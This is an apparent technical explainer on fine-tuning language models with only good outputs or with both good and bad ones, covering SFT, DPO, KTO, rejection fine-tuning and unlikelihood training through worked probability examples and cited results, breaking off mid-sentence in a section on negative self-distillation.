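# Fine-Tuning Language Models on Good Outputs Only or on Good and Bad Outputs

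## Background: labelled outputs, likelihood and the reference model

Fine-tuning means further training a language model that has already learned to predict what comes next in text by training on a very large body of it. Developers use fine-tuning to turn the model into an assistant that answers questions, or to make it good at one kind of task. The data are prompts paired with outputs. Some outputs are worth imitating, while others are bad because a user disliked them or a checking program found the final answer wrong. A developer can train on the good outputs alone, or train on both so that the model learns to imitate the good ones and produce the bad ones less often.

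Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) makes a similar distinction. Fine-tuning on examples to imitate adjusts the model token by token towards particular text. Training from human feedback works on whole responses and also trains the model to avoid certain kinds of response. Both approaches change the probability that the model assigns to an output.

### The probability of an output

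A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each position it computes a score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities: it exponentiates each one and divides by the total, so that the results sum to one. The probability of a whole output $y$ for a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its $T$ tokens, each one conditional on the prompt and on the tokens before it:

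$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

An output of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36. This calculation works for any text, including text the model would almost never write, so a developer can train on outputs from other sources.

Products like this shrink fast. An answer of 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a probability of about seven in ten billion. Researchers therefore work with the logarithm of the output's probability, called its log-likelihood, which turns the product into a sum. The three-token output has a log-likelihood of −1.02. A log-likelihood is never above zero, and a drop of one nat, the unit for natural logarithms, means the output is about 2.7 times less likely.

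The model in training goes by the name of the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, and its symbol is $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the adjustable parameters. Training defines a loss, a number to make small, and a gradient step moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, write the plainest losses for a good output $y^+$ and a bad output $y^-$ as follows (averaged over the data):

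$$L^{+} = -\log \pi_\theta(y^{+} \mid x) \qquad\qquad L^{-} = +\log \pi_\theta(y^{-} \mid x)$$

Lowering $L^{+}$ raises the likelihood of the good output, and lowering $L^{-}$ reduces the likelihood of the bad one. The two losses differ in form only by a sign, but $L^{+}$ cannot fall below zero, which it reaches when the good output has probability 1, while $L^{-}$ can fall indefinitely. Cutting a bad output's probability from 0.35 to 0.035 lowers $L^{-}$ by 2.30, and cutting it again to 0.0035 lowers the loss by another 2.30. As Wang and colleagues point out, $L^{-}$ also has a term for the output to suppress but none for whatever should replace it.

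### Three kinds of training data

Hugging Face's *Dataset formats and types*, a guide to the company's open-source training library TRL, uses one unfinished sentence to illustrate the relevant kinds of data.

| Kind of data | Record |
|---|---|
| Demonstration | prompt: "The sky is"; completion: "blue." |
| Unpaired label | prompt: "The sky is"; completion: "blue."; label: True |
| Preference pair | prompt: "The sky is"; chosen: "blue."; rejected: "green." |

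A demonstration is an output for the model to imitate. An unpaired label marks a single output as good or bad. A bad example has the same form as the record above, with "green." as the completion and False as the label. A preference pair holds two outputs for one prompt, with one marked as better.

A function in Hugging Face's *Data Utilities* splits pairs into separately labelled outputs, turning two pairs into four rows. TRL has no conversion in the other direction, because a single labelled output has no partner. "Rejected" in a pair means worse than the other output, which is not necessarily bad, so when a reviewer compares two excellent answers, one of them is still labelled False after the split. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, split pairs this way to test their method for learning from unpaired labels, and they call the assumption behind the split naive. They wanted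 such a method because good-or-bad feedback is more abundant than preferences, and cheaper and faster to collect.

### One prompt with four possible answers

An invented example shows how imitation and avoidance each change probabilities. A prompt has four possible answers. A and B are correct, with probability 0.30 each. C is wrong but is the most likely answer, at 0.35. D is also wrong, at 0.05. Each answer has one logit, as if the model chose the whole answer in one step.

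In this case, a step that raises the log-likelihood of A raises A's logit by the step size times (1 − 0.30) and lowers every other logit by the step size times that answer's own probability. A step that lowers the log-likelihood of C lowers C's logit by the step size times (1 − 0.35) and raises every other logit by the step size times that answer's own probability. The table uses a step size of 1, far larger than a real one, to make the changes visible. It also shows the limit of imitating A, and the result of removing C completely and scaling up the remaining probabilities to sum to one.

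| Answer | Start | One step towards A | Only A imitated, in the limit | One step against C | C removed, rest rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 0.30 | 0.54 | 1 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| B (correct) | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| C (wrong) | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0 | 0.17 | 0 |
| D (wrong) | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.08 |

A model trained to imitate A ends up always right, but it no longer produces B, an equally correct answer that was missing from the data. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) derive the same effect for single tokens, where reinforcing a sampled correct token lowers the probability of all the others, including those that would also have led to a correct answer.

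Removing C keeps A and B equally likely and raises the chance of a correct answer from 0.60 to 0.92. D is also wrong, but the label on C carries no information about it, so D gets a share of the freed probability, which keeps the chance of a correct answer below 1. A bad label identifies an output to avoid but not what to produce instead, so the model shifts toward outputs that were already likely.

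The rescaling in the last column is an idealisation, and real gradient steps leave D with less probability. After one step against C, D has hardly moved (0.0503), and a second step of the same size lowers it to 0.042 because A and B grow faster and take probability from it. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) describes this as a rich-get-richer dynamic and gives the same formula, in which each alternative's logit rises in proportion to its current probability. The tendency of negative steps to concentrate probability on the outputs the model already favours is called the squeezing effect, which *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) discusses at length.

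In the four-answer case, the fall in D's probability is welcome because D is wrong. But it falls only because it was low to begin with. It would have fallen just as much if D had been correct, and A's probability would have risen just as much if A had been wrong but unlabelled. Opinions on the same equation therefore differ. Zhu and colleagues count the proportional boost as a strength because it uses what the model already knows to guide the search, while *Anchored Policy Optimization* treats it as a flaw that deprives valid but less likely lines of reasoning of probability. Which description fits depends on how good the model's most likely answers already are.

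The pushes also differ in how their size changes during training. Each is proportional to one minus the token's probability, so the push on A's logit shrinks as A is learned, while the push on C's logit grows as C becomes less likely. Zhu and colleagues avoid this growth by analysing a loss based on the probability instead of its logarithm. This multiplies every push by the sampled token's probability, which leaves the directions unchanged but makes the push on a wrong answer shrink as that answer becomes rare.

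In a real network, unlike a model with four free logits, all outputs share the same parameters, so a training step that makes one answer less likely also changes the probabilities of other answers, including answers to other prompts.

### KL divergence and three uses of the word "reference"

Many methods limit how far training can carry the policy from where it began, and for that they need a measure of distance between two distributions. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For distributions $p$ and $q$ over the same outputs it is

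$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_{y} p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. In the four-answer case, let $q$ be the starting distribution and $p$ the trained one. Removing C multiplies the probability of each remaining answer by 1/0.65, so the KL divergence is log(1/0.65), or 0.43. Imitating A until the model always produces it gives log(1/0.30), or 1.20. By this measure, imitation moves the model almost three times as far. Swapping $p$ and $q$ would make both results infinite, because the trained model gives zero probability to at least one answer the original could produce.

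The distribution used as $q$ usually comes from a reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, whose probabilities appear in the loss but whose parameters never change. It is normally the model from which training starts. Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer*, for example, uses the policy as it stood before the first step unless the developer supplies another model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that, in training from human feedback, the reference model keeps the policy close to the text on which the learned reward is accurate and preserves some variety in the answers.

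Comparing the two models on a single output gives the implied reward, $r_\theta(x, y)$. It is the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, or log-ratio, which equals the difference between the two log-likelihoods:

$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The implied reward is positive if training has made the output more likely than it was under the reference model, and negative if training has made it less likely. The single step against C in the table halves C's probability, so C's implied reward is −0.69.

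The old policy, $\pi_{\text{old}}$, is easy to confuse with the reference model. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, receives scores for them, and often takes several gradient steps on the same batch. The old policy is the version of the model that generated the batch, and the loss uses the ratio of $\pi_\theta$ to $\pi_{\text{old}}$ to track how the model has changed since then. The old policy is replaced with each new batch, whereas the reference model normally stays fixed for the whole run. The loss of GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, uses both models, with $\pi_{\text{old}}$ in the ratio and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ in a separate KL penalty, as Zhu and colleagues set it out. The two can also be the same model, as in one of Ethayarajh and colleagues' baselines, where they never updated the old policy and left it equal to the reference model.

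KTO adds a reference point, $z_0$, which is a number, not a model. It is the level of implied reward that the method treats as neither gain nor loss, and Ethayarajh and colleagues define it as the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model. With C removed in the example, $z_0$ is 0.43. The implied rewards of A, B and D are also 0.43 each, so all three are at the reference point. They are more likely than before, but no more so than the model's outputs in general.

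### DPO, the paired method

The standard method for preference pairs is direct preference optimization, or DPO, and it serves as the yardstick for most methods that use unpaired labels. For a preferred output $y^+$ and a rejected output $y^-$, Rafailov and colleagues define its loss as

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^{+} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^{+} \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^{-} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^{-} \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

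Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a positive constant that controls how strongly the method keeps the policy close to the reference model. The bracket is the implied reward of the preferred output minus that of the rejected one. A gradient step raises the likelihood of the preferred output and lowers that of the rejected one, and gives the most weight to pairs that the implied rewards still rank in the wrong order.

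DPO only partly solves the problem of the missing target. Each pair does contain something better than the bad output, but the loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. For the pair in which A beats C, the bracket equals 1.61 if training doubles A to 0.60 and cuts C to 0.14 (log 2 − log 0.4). It also equals 1.61 if training halves A to 0.15 and cuts C to 0.035 (log 0.5 − log 0.1), so the loss is the same. In the second case, B and D together have more than four fifths of the probability, and no term in the formula determines how it is divided between them.

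This happens in practice. In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, Mouiche and Bahi (2026) trained Pythia-410M, a small open model, with DPO on human comparisons of assistant replies. The log-likelihood of the rejected replies fell by 26.35, but that of the preferred replies also fell by 11.90, making them roughly 150,000 times less likely. The log-likelihood of the outputs that the model already ranked highest rose by 5.85. The size of the drop for preferred replies depends on the loss as well as the data. With IPO, another loss for preference pairs, their log-likelihood fell by only 0.95 in the same test.

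## Supervised fine-tuning: learning from good outputs only

Supervised fine-tuning, or SFT, trains a model on demonstrations and nothing else. The loss is the $L^{+}$ defined earlier, written out token by token and averaged over a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of prompts and demonstrations:

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Researchers call this the cross-entropy loss. Pre-training uses the same loss on different data. In SFT, the model predicts each token of a demonstration from the demonstration's earlier tokens, so SFT never trains it to continue from its own mistakes.

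### The target of the loss

Let $p_{\text{data}}$ be the distribution from which the demonstrations for a prompt come. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, give the standard decomposition of the loss:

$$-\sum_y p_{\text{data}}(y \mid x) \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{data}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta) + H(p_{\text{data}})$$

The last term, the entropy of the data, is larger when the demonstrations are more varied. It does not depend on the model, so minimising the loss minimises the KL divergence from the data distribution to the model. The divergence is zero when the model produces every output exactly as often as the demonstrators do.

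Suppose that three quarters of the demonstrations for the prompt with four possible answers give A and one quarter give B. Both answers start at probability 0.30, so the loss starts at −log 0.30, or 1.20. Of this, 0.56 is entropy and 0.64 is KL divergence. Training can remove only the KL divergence, so the loss reaches its minimum of 0.56 when the model gives A a probability of 0.75 and B a probability of 0.25.

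The loss thus has a lower bound, and the data determine which model reaches it, so SFT needs no reference model. The loss $L^{-}$ has neither a lower bound nor a target, so a developer must limit it some other way. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, reach the same conclusion from reinforcement learning. Removing the wrong answers from a training set leaves a bounded objective, and they attribute the stability of SFT to that bound.

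### Drift and forgetting

The SFT loss has no term that keeps the model close to the starting model, and it includes only prompts from the dataset. SFT can therefore change the model a lot and damage abilities that the demonstrations do not exercise. Researchers call this damage catastrophic forgetting.

How far the model moves depends on which correct answers the dataset contains. The KL divergence of the trained model from the starting one is 1.20 if every demonstration gives A, and log(1/0.60), or 0.51, if A and B appear equally often, although the trained model is always right in both cases.

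In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) used a small experiment to test how the choice among correct outputs affects forgetting. The task was to look at a handwritten digit and name any digit of the same parity, so for a 4 every even digit counted as correct. They pretrained a small network on this task and on recognising clothes, fine-tuned it on the digits alone, and measured how much worse it became at clothes. SFT on one arbitrary set of correct labels caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning did, but SFT on the always-correct labelling closest to the base model in KL divergence caused less. A curve based only on the KL divergence between the fine-tuned and base models, measured on the new task, accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. In their language-model experiments the figure was 71%.

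Their evidence also suggests that SFT causes forgetting because it doesn't train on fresh samples from the current model, rather than because it lacks bad examples. A form of reinforcement learning that draws such samples but gives wrong answers zero weight, and so learns from good outputs only, also stayed closer to the base model than SFT did.

A developer can still add a penalty on the KL divergence between the starting model and the model being trained. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested this as a baseline with 10,000 examples per task. Adding the penalty to SFT changed Qwen2.5-7B's average maths accuracy from 16.73% to 16.79%. It lowered LLaMA-2-7B's average medical accuracy from 33.37% to 30.95%, below the 31.38% the model scored before fine-tuning. These scores cover only the subjects in the training data, so the penalty may have protected other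 abilities.

### The gradient for one demonstrated token

Let $z_j$ be the logit of token $j$, $p_j$ its probability, and $k$ the demonstrated token. The softmax gives $\log p_k = z_k - \log \sum_i e^{z_i}$. The derivative of the first term with respect to $z_j$ is 1 if $j$ is the demonstrated token and 0 otherwise, and the derivative of the second sum's logarithm is $p_j$. Hence

$$\frac{\partial(-\log p_k)}{\partial z_j} = p_j - \mathbb{1}[j = k]$$

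A gradient descent step of size $\eta$ raises the demonstrated token's logit by $\eta(1 - p_k)$ and lowers every other logit by $\eta p_j$.

The step towards A in the four-answer example followed this rule. B, a correct answer, lost about a third of its probability. C, a wrong answer, lost slightly more, but only because it started out more likely. The calculation would be the same if B were wrong and C were correct.

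Because the push on a demonstrated token fades as the model learns it, the cross-entropy loss is a saturating loss.

The average push on each logit over a dataset is the answer's share of the demonstrations minus its probability under the model. If three quarters of the demonstrations are A and one quarter are B, the pushes on the four logits are +0.45, −0.05, −0.35 and −0.05. B's logit falls even though B is among the demonstrations, because the model already produces B more often than the demonstrators do.

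The logits of the other tokens always fall, but the probability of one of them can still rise. Suppose a model gives one token a probability of 0.90 and two others 0.05 each. A small step towards one of the rare tokens lowers the dominant token's probability so much that the other rare token's probability also rises slightly.

### What demonstrations leave out

An output that is missing from the data contributes nothing to the cross-entropy sum. Its probability falls only because all the probabilities must add up to one, and it falls in the same way whether the output is harmful or a good answer that nobody wrote down. Even this indirect effect occurs only in contexts that appear in the demonstrations. A bad reply that opens with a different word soon reaches contexts that no demonstration contains, and how its probability changes there depends on how the network generalises.

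In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) fine-tuned OPT-350M, a small open model from Meta, on only the preferred replies in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human comparisons between assistant replies. The log-probability of the rejected replies rose along with that of the preferred ones, even though the rejected replies were left out of training. Some rejected replies ended up more likely than the preferred ones.

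Hong and colleagues explain this by the absence of any penalty on unwanted tokens in the cross-entropy loss. That is only part of the explanation, since the gradient above does lower the competing tokens at each demonstrated position. Shared parameters account for the rest. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) sets out a formula, due to Ren and Sutherland, for how one small training step on prompt $x$ with output $y$ changes the first-token log-probabilities for another prompt $x'$:

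$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x') \approx -\eta \, \mathcal{A}(x') \, \mathcal{K}(x', x) \, \mathcal{G}(x, y)$$

$\mathcal{G}$ is the logit gradient derived above. $\mathcal{K}$, the empirical neural tangent kernel, measures how much a parameter change that moves the logits for $x$ also moves the logits for $x'$. $\mathcal{A}$ converts changes in logits into changes in log-probabilities. If the network treats two contexts alike, a token that becomes more likely in one tends to become more likely in the other. Later positions behave similarly, since the text so far counts as part of the prompt. Two replies to the same question usually share a topic, a tone and much of their vocabulary, so training on one can easily raise the probability of the other. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* uses the same framework to suggest why hallucinations often get worse after SFT.

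The ORPO observation comes from a pilot study with one small model, and the rejected replies in HH-RLHF are not necessarily bad. OPT-350M also had to learn to write dialogue, which would make both kinds of reply more likely, so part of the rise was probably desirable. The result is still evidence that imitating the better reply does not reliably teach a model to distinguish it from a somewhat worse one. DPO has the opposite problem, as in the Pythia-410M run where both kinds of reply became less likely.

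### Rejection fine-tuning

A developer who has good and bad labels can use them without changing the loss. In rejection fine-tuning, the model writes several answers to each prompt, a checking program or a reward model marks them, and the developer discards the bad ones and runs SFT on the rest. The developer uses the bad labels only for this filtering. *Agent Q* (2024) calls this procedure reinforced fine-tuning, and Le Roux and colleagues list STaR, ReST and ReST-EM as examples of it.

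For the four-answer prompt, sampling from the starting model and discarding C and D leaves equal numbers of A and B. The training target is therefore the starting model's distribution, restricted to correct answers and rescaled. This target keeps B, and its KL divergence from the starting model, 0.51, is the smallest possible for a model that is always correct. In theory, then, rejection fine-tuning should cause little drift.

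Rejection fine-tuning still causes considerable forgetting. Chen and colleagues compared three ways of training Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models of 1 to 8 billion parameters: SFT on correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter model, rejection fine-tuning on the starting model's own correct answers, and GRPO. For similar gains on the training task, rejection fine-tuning lost significantly more accuracy on other tasks than GRPO did. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth reduced the forgetting, but the model then couldn't reach the same accuracy on the new task, even with more passes over the data. Generating new answers at the start of each pass reduced forgetting substantially. This fits the result of Shenfeld and colleagues, because the starting model's answers become less like the current model's own as training goes on. The loss has no term that limits how far the model moves from the starting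 model, and *Agent Q* notes that the only limit is the number of training rounds.

Discarding wrong answers is also wasteful, especially on hard problems. If a model solves a problem 2% of the time, all four answers in a batch will be wrong 92% of the time, and the developer will have nothing to train on for that problem. Hard problems therefore drop out of the dataset, leaving mostly easy ones.

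The discarded answers may also contain good reasoning. Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Mistakes*, had Qwen3-8B write solutions to maths problems. They then fine-tuned one copy of Qwen2.5-7B to imitate solutions with correct final answers and another to imitate solutions with wrong ones. The two models had almost the same maths accuracy, at 53.51% and 53.48%. On general reasoning benchmarks, the model trained on correct solutions averaged 51.44%, while the one trained on wrong solutions averaged 66.19%. Training on wrong solutions led to higher general reasoning scores in all five models they tested.

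The experiment by Tian and colleagues is evidence that a filter on final answers throws away useful text, but it doesn't show that imitating errors is good for a model. When they had Gemini 2.5 Pro classify the 3,660 wrong maths solutions, it put 2,599 of them in a category called "Evaluation System" and only 195 among the logical errors. The category's name suggests that many of these solutions failed because of the grading and not the reasoning.

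### A lower bound on expected reward

Rejection fine-tuning looks like plain imitation, but it also improves a quantity that reinforcement learning maximises. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, apply an older argument from reinforcement learning to show this. Let $R(y)$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let $\mu$ be the distribution that produced the samples, which in rejection fine-tuning is the old policy. The expected reward $J$ is the chance that the policy answers correctly:

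$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\!\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\mu(y)} R(y)\right] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\!\left[\left(1 + \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\mu(y)}\right) R(y)\right]$$

The equality rewrites an average over the policy's answers as a weighted average over the stored answers. It holds only if $\mu$ could have produced every correct answer the policy can produce. The inequality follows from $u \geq 1 + \log u$, which holds for any positive $u$. On the right-hand side, only $\log \pi_\theta(y)$ changes during training, and $R(y)$ removes the wrong answers. Maximising the right-hand side is therefore the same as SFT on the correct answers.

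Since $u = 1 + \log u$ only at $u = 1$, the bound is exact when the policy gives every correct answer the same probability as $\mu$ does. It loosens as the policy moves away. The four-answer example shows by how much:

| Policy | Chance of a correct answer | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Start: A 0.30, B 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| A 0.50, B 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| A 0.99, B 0.01 | 1.00 | −0.06 |

The last policy is always right, but its bound is below zero because it almost never outputs B. The loose bound doesn't reduce accuracy here, since the policy with the highest bound is also always right.

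Discarding failures does harm when success depends partly on luck. Qin and Springenberg give the example of two levers, where the left one pays out half the time and the right one always pays out. If the data come from pulling each equally often, the successes contain two right pulls for every left one. SFT copies that ratio, so the resulting policy earns 5/6 on average, while always pulling the right lever would earn 1. The filter has removed the left lever's failures, which were the evidence that it is worse. Sampling from the new policy and filtering again doubles the odds of the right lever each time, so the average reward rises to 0.90 and then 0.94. Repeated rounds get close to the best policy, but each round requires new samples.

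Qin and Springenberg's alternative, importance-weighted SFT, multiplies each correct answer's loss by $q(y)/\mu(y)$, where $q$ is a slightly outdated copy of the policy. The bound gets tighter as $q$ gets closer to the policy. In the lever example, training with these weights leads to a policy that always pulls right. The weights can also become too large, so Qin and Springenberg clip or smooth them. Computing the weights requires keeping a frozen reference model in memory.

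They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 curated solutions, and the model scored 66.7% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, against 56.7% for plain SFT on the same data, a difference of three problems out of 30. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, it scored 64.1%, against 60.6% for plain SFT. The advantage has not carried over to every model. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) reports that with LLaMA-3.2-3B the weighted version scored 5.13% on the Math500 benchmark, below the 8.65% of plain SFT.

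## Unlikelihood training and control tokens: using bad outputs without a reference model

Rejection fine-tuning uses bad labels only to decide which outputs to discard. Two older techniques train on the bad outputs, and neither requires a reference model. Unlikelihood training lowers the probability of unwanted tokens. With control tokens, the model is trained to imitate both good and bad outputs, each marked with its own label, and the developer supplies the good label when generating text.

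### The unlikelihood loss

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, wanted to stop language models from repeating themselves. When their baseline model always chose the likeliest next token, 43% of the short token sequences in its text were repeats, against 0.5% in human text. They kept the ordinary likelihood loss and added a term for each token $c$ that the model should avoid, multiplied by a weight $\alpha$:

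$$L_{\text{UL}} = -\log(1 - p_c)$$

This first use needed no human labels. The loss penalised tokens that had already appeared in the preceding text, except the correct next token. In a second version, the model wrote a continuation and the loss penalised the tokens in repeated phrases. Fine-tuning this way reduced repetition substantially in under 1,500 updates. Later researchers applied the same loss to every token of an output labelled as bad.

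The plain alternative is to minimise $\log p_c$, the loss $L^{-}$ from the background section. The derivatives of the two losses with respect to the token's logit are

$$\frac{\partial \log p_c}{\partial z_c} = 1 - p_c \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial\,[-\log(1-p_c)]}{\partial z_c} = p_c$$

| Probability of the bad token | log p | Downward push from log p | −log(1 − p) | Downward push from −log(1 − p) |
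|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | −0.01 | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.99 |
| 0.50 | −0.69 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.35 | −1.05 | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| 0.001 | −6.91 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

When the model gives an unwanted token a probability of only 0.001, descent on log p still pushes the token's logit down at almost full strength, and the loss keeps falling without a lower bound. The unlikelihood loss barely pushes the logit down at that probability and cannot fall below zero, so it is a saturating loss.

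*Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), a paper on making models forget chosen text, reports that models trained with the unbounded loss produce gibberish, even when a second loss term trains them on text they should retain.

The two losses are more alike than the table suggests. Each lowers the bad token's logit and raises every other logit in proportion to that token's probability. An unlikelihood step is the plain step multiplied by $p_c/(1-p_c)$. With small steps and one free logit per answer, both losses therefore move the model along the same path at different speeds. The unlikelihood loss protects the model only by slowing down as the bad token's probability falls, so halving a probability of 0.001 takes more than a thousand times as many steps as with the plain loss.

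### One step against a wrong answer

In the four-answer example, the arithmetic behind the single step against C shows where the probability goes. That step, of size 1 against log p, lowers C's logit by 0.65, raises those of A and B by 0.30 each, and raises D's by 0.05. Adding an amount to a logit multiplies the answer's weight by the exponential of that amount:

- A and B: 0.30 × 1.35 = 0.405 each
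- C: 0.35 × 0.52 = 0.183
- D: 0.05 × 1.05 = 0.053

The weights sum to 1.045. Dividing by this total gives 0.39 each for A and B, 0.17 for C and 0.05 for D. An unlikelihood step of the same size would leave A and B at 0.35 each, C at 0.25 and D at 0.05.

The total of 1.045 is also the average growth factor, weighted by the starting probabilities. An answer gains probability only if its factor is above that average. A and B are well above it, and D is barely above it. The average is this low only because C, with a factor of 0.52, started with more than a third of the probability.

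### The squeezing effect

Now suppose the label is on D, the wrong answer the model rarely gives. D's factor is 0.39, but D has so little probability that it hardly affects the average, which is 1.33. A and B have factors of 1.35 and gain slightly. C, the most likely answer, has a factor of 1.42 and gains more. At the second step, the average rises to 1.38, above the 1.36 of A and B, so the two correct answers start to lose probability.

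| Answer | Start | 1 step against log p of D | 5 steps | 10 steps | 10 unlikelihood steps against D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.30 |
| B (correct) | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.30 |
| C (wrong) | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.91 | 0.36 |
| D (wrong) | 0.05 | 0.01 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | 0.03 |

Ten plain steps against a rare mistake reduce the chance of a correct answer from 0.60 to 0.09. Almost all the probability ends up on C, a different mistake. The first step provides nearly all the benefit, and the other nine mostly move probability from A and B to C.

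Ren and Sutherland (2024) named this the squeezing effect in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*. For a softmax classifier with fixed features, they proved that penalising one output in a gradient step always lowers its probability and raises that of the most likely remaining output. The other outputs all gain equally if the starting distribution is flat, but they all lose probability if one output dominates. The effect is stronger when the penalised output is already improbable and when the learning rate is high.

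Fine-tuning often meets both conditions on the starting distribution. A pretrained model puts most of its probability on a few next tokens, and a bad reply from a person or another model may be one it would almost never write. Bad replies sampled from the model itself are usually more probable, so penalising them causes less squeezing. Ren and Sutherland offer this as one reason DPO tends to work better on fresh samples from the current model than on a fixed dataset.

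They also looked for the effect in real models, training Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of up to 2.8 billion parameters with DPO on 5,000 preference pairs. During training, the preferred and rejected replies both became less likely, as did the rephrasings and other text they tracked from outside the training data. To see where the probability had gone, they followed the most likely token at each position of the preferred reply. The summed log-probability of those tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs (passes through the data). SFT had raised the log-probability of its own demonstrations more slowly, from −130 to −90. The most likely tokens don't necessarily form a good reply, and Ren and Sutherland suggest that squeezing may explain why some models start repeating phrases after preference training.

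DPO also raises the probability of the preferred reply, so the theorem about a single negative step doesn't fully describe it. Wang and colleagues have since tested how well the one-step account holds over a whole training run.

Ren and Sutherland's remedy was to make the bad replies more likely before DPO by running SFT on both the preferred and the rejected replies. Before DPO, this model won 47% of comparisons with one trained with SFT on only the preferred replies. After four epochs of DPO on both models, it won 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude. By six epochs, its win rates had fallen to 67% and 54%. The gain fits the theory, but the SFT stage also exposed the model to twice as many replies, which might have helped by itself.

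Mouiche and Bahi instead weaken the push on a rejected reply once its probability is very low. They leave the push intact elsewhere because, they argue, many rejected replies remain informative. The unlikelihood loss also weakens its push as a token becomes less likely, based on the token's probability alone. Later losses such as NPO weaken theirs as an output becomes unlikely relative to a reference model.

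### Unlikelihood training on whole answers

A wrong solution to a maths problem consists mostly of ordinary words, punctuation and correct steps. This is a problem for the unlikelihood loss, which pushes down hardest on the tokens with the highest probability. A comma with a probability of 0.99 gets a downward push of 0.99 from this loss, but an upward push of only 0.01 from the likelihood loss on good outputs.

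Suppose a token follows the same context equally often in good and bad outputs. The likelihood loss raises its logit by $1-p$ and the unlikelihood loss lowers it by $\alpha p$, so the two balance at $p = 1/(1+\alpha)$. A comma that should be almost certain therefore settles at a probability of 0.5 when $\alpha = 1$ and 0.9999 when $\alpha = 0.0001$.

Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning*, used a weight of 0.0001. They say they kept it small to avoid vanishing or exploding gradients. But in exact arithmetic, the unlikelihood gradient on any logit never exceeds $\alpha$, so the conflict over shared tokens is probably a better explanation.

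Their method trains a model to imitate a stronger model's correct solutions, chosen because the model being trained gave them low probability. It also applies the unlikelihood loss to wrong solutions that this model gave very high probability, sampled from a lightly fine-tuned version of the same model. Choosing wrong solutions that are already probable avoids the worst case of squeezing. They used 50,000 solutions of each kind and no reference model. The table gives average accuracy in percent on six maths benchmarks, before and after a further stage of reinforcement learning (RL).

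| Fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-Math | 1.5B | 1.5B after RL | 7B | 7B after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen solutions | 20.2 | 22.7 | 35.7 | 37.8 |
| Improbable correct solutions | 26.2 | 28.4 | 38.8 | 41.3 |
| The same, plus unlikelihood on wrong ones | 25.6 | 29.0 | 37.0 | 41.3 |

Most of the improvement came from choosing better demonstrations. Adding the bad outputs lowered accuracy slightly at first. After reinforcement learning, it gave the smaller model a gain of 0.6 points and the larger model no gain. Mu and colleagues included the unlikelihood term mainly to keep the model's outputs varied for the reinforcement learning stage, and the 7B model's outputs were more varied early in that stage.

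The weight was also hard to set. On the AIME 2024 competition, the 1.5B model scored 35.4% with a weight of 0.0001, 26.7% with 0.0003 and 30.2% with 0.0005. The competition has only 30 problems, so the uneven pattern may be partly noise.

Pei, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Negative Self-Distillation*, try to penalise only the tokens that belong to bad reasoning. The model writes a solution, and a frozen copy of the starting model scores each token twice. The first time, the frozen copy sees only the problem. The second time, it also sees an instruction to reason badly, for example as a careless reasoner. If the instruction raises the token's probability, the increase $G$ becomes the weight of the penalty:

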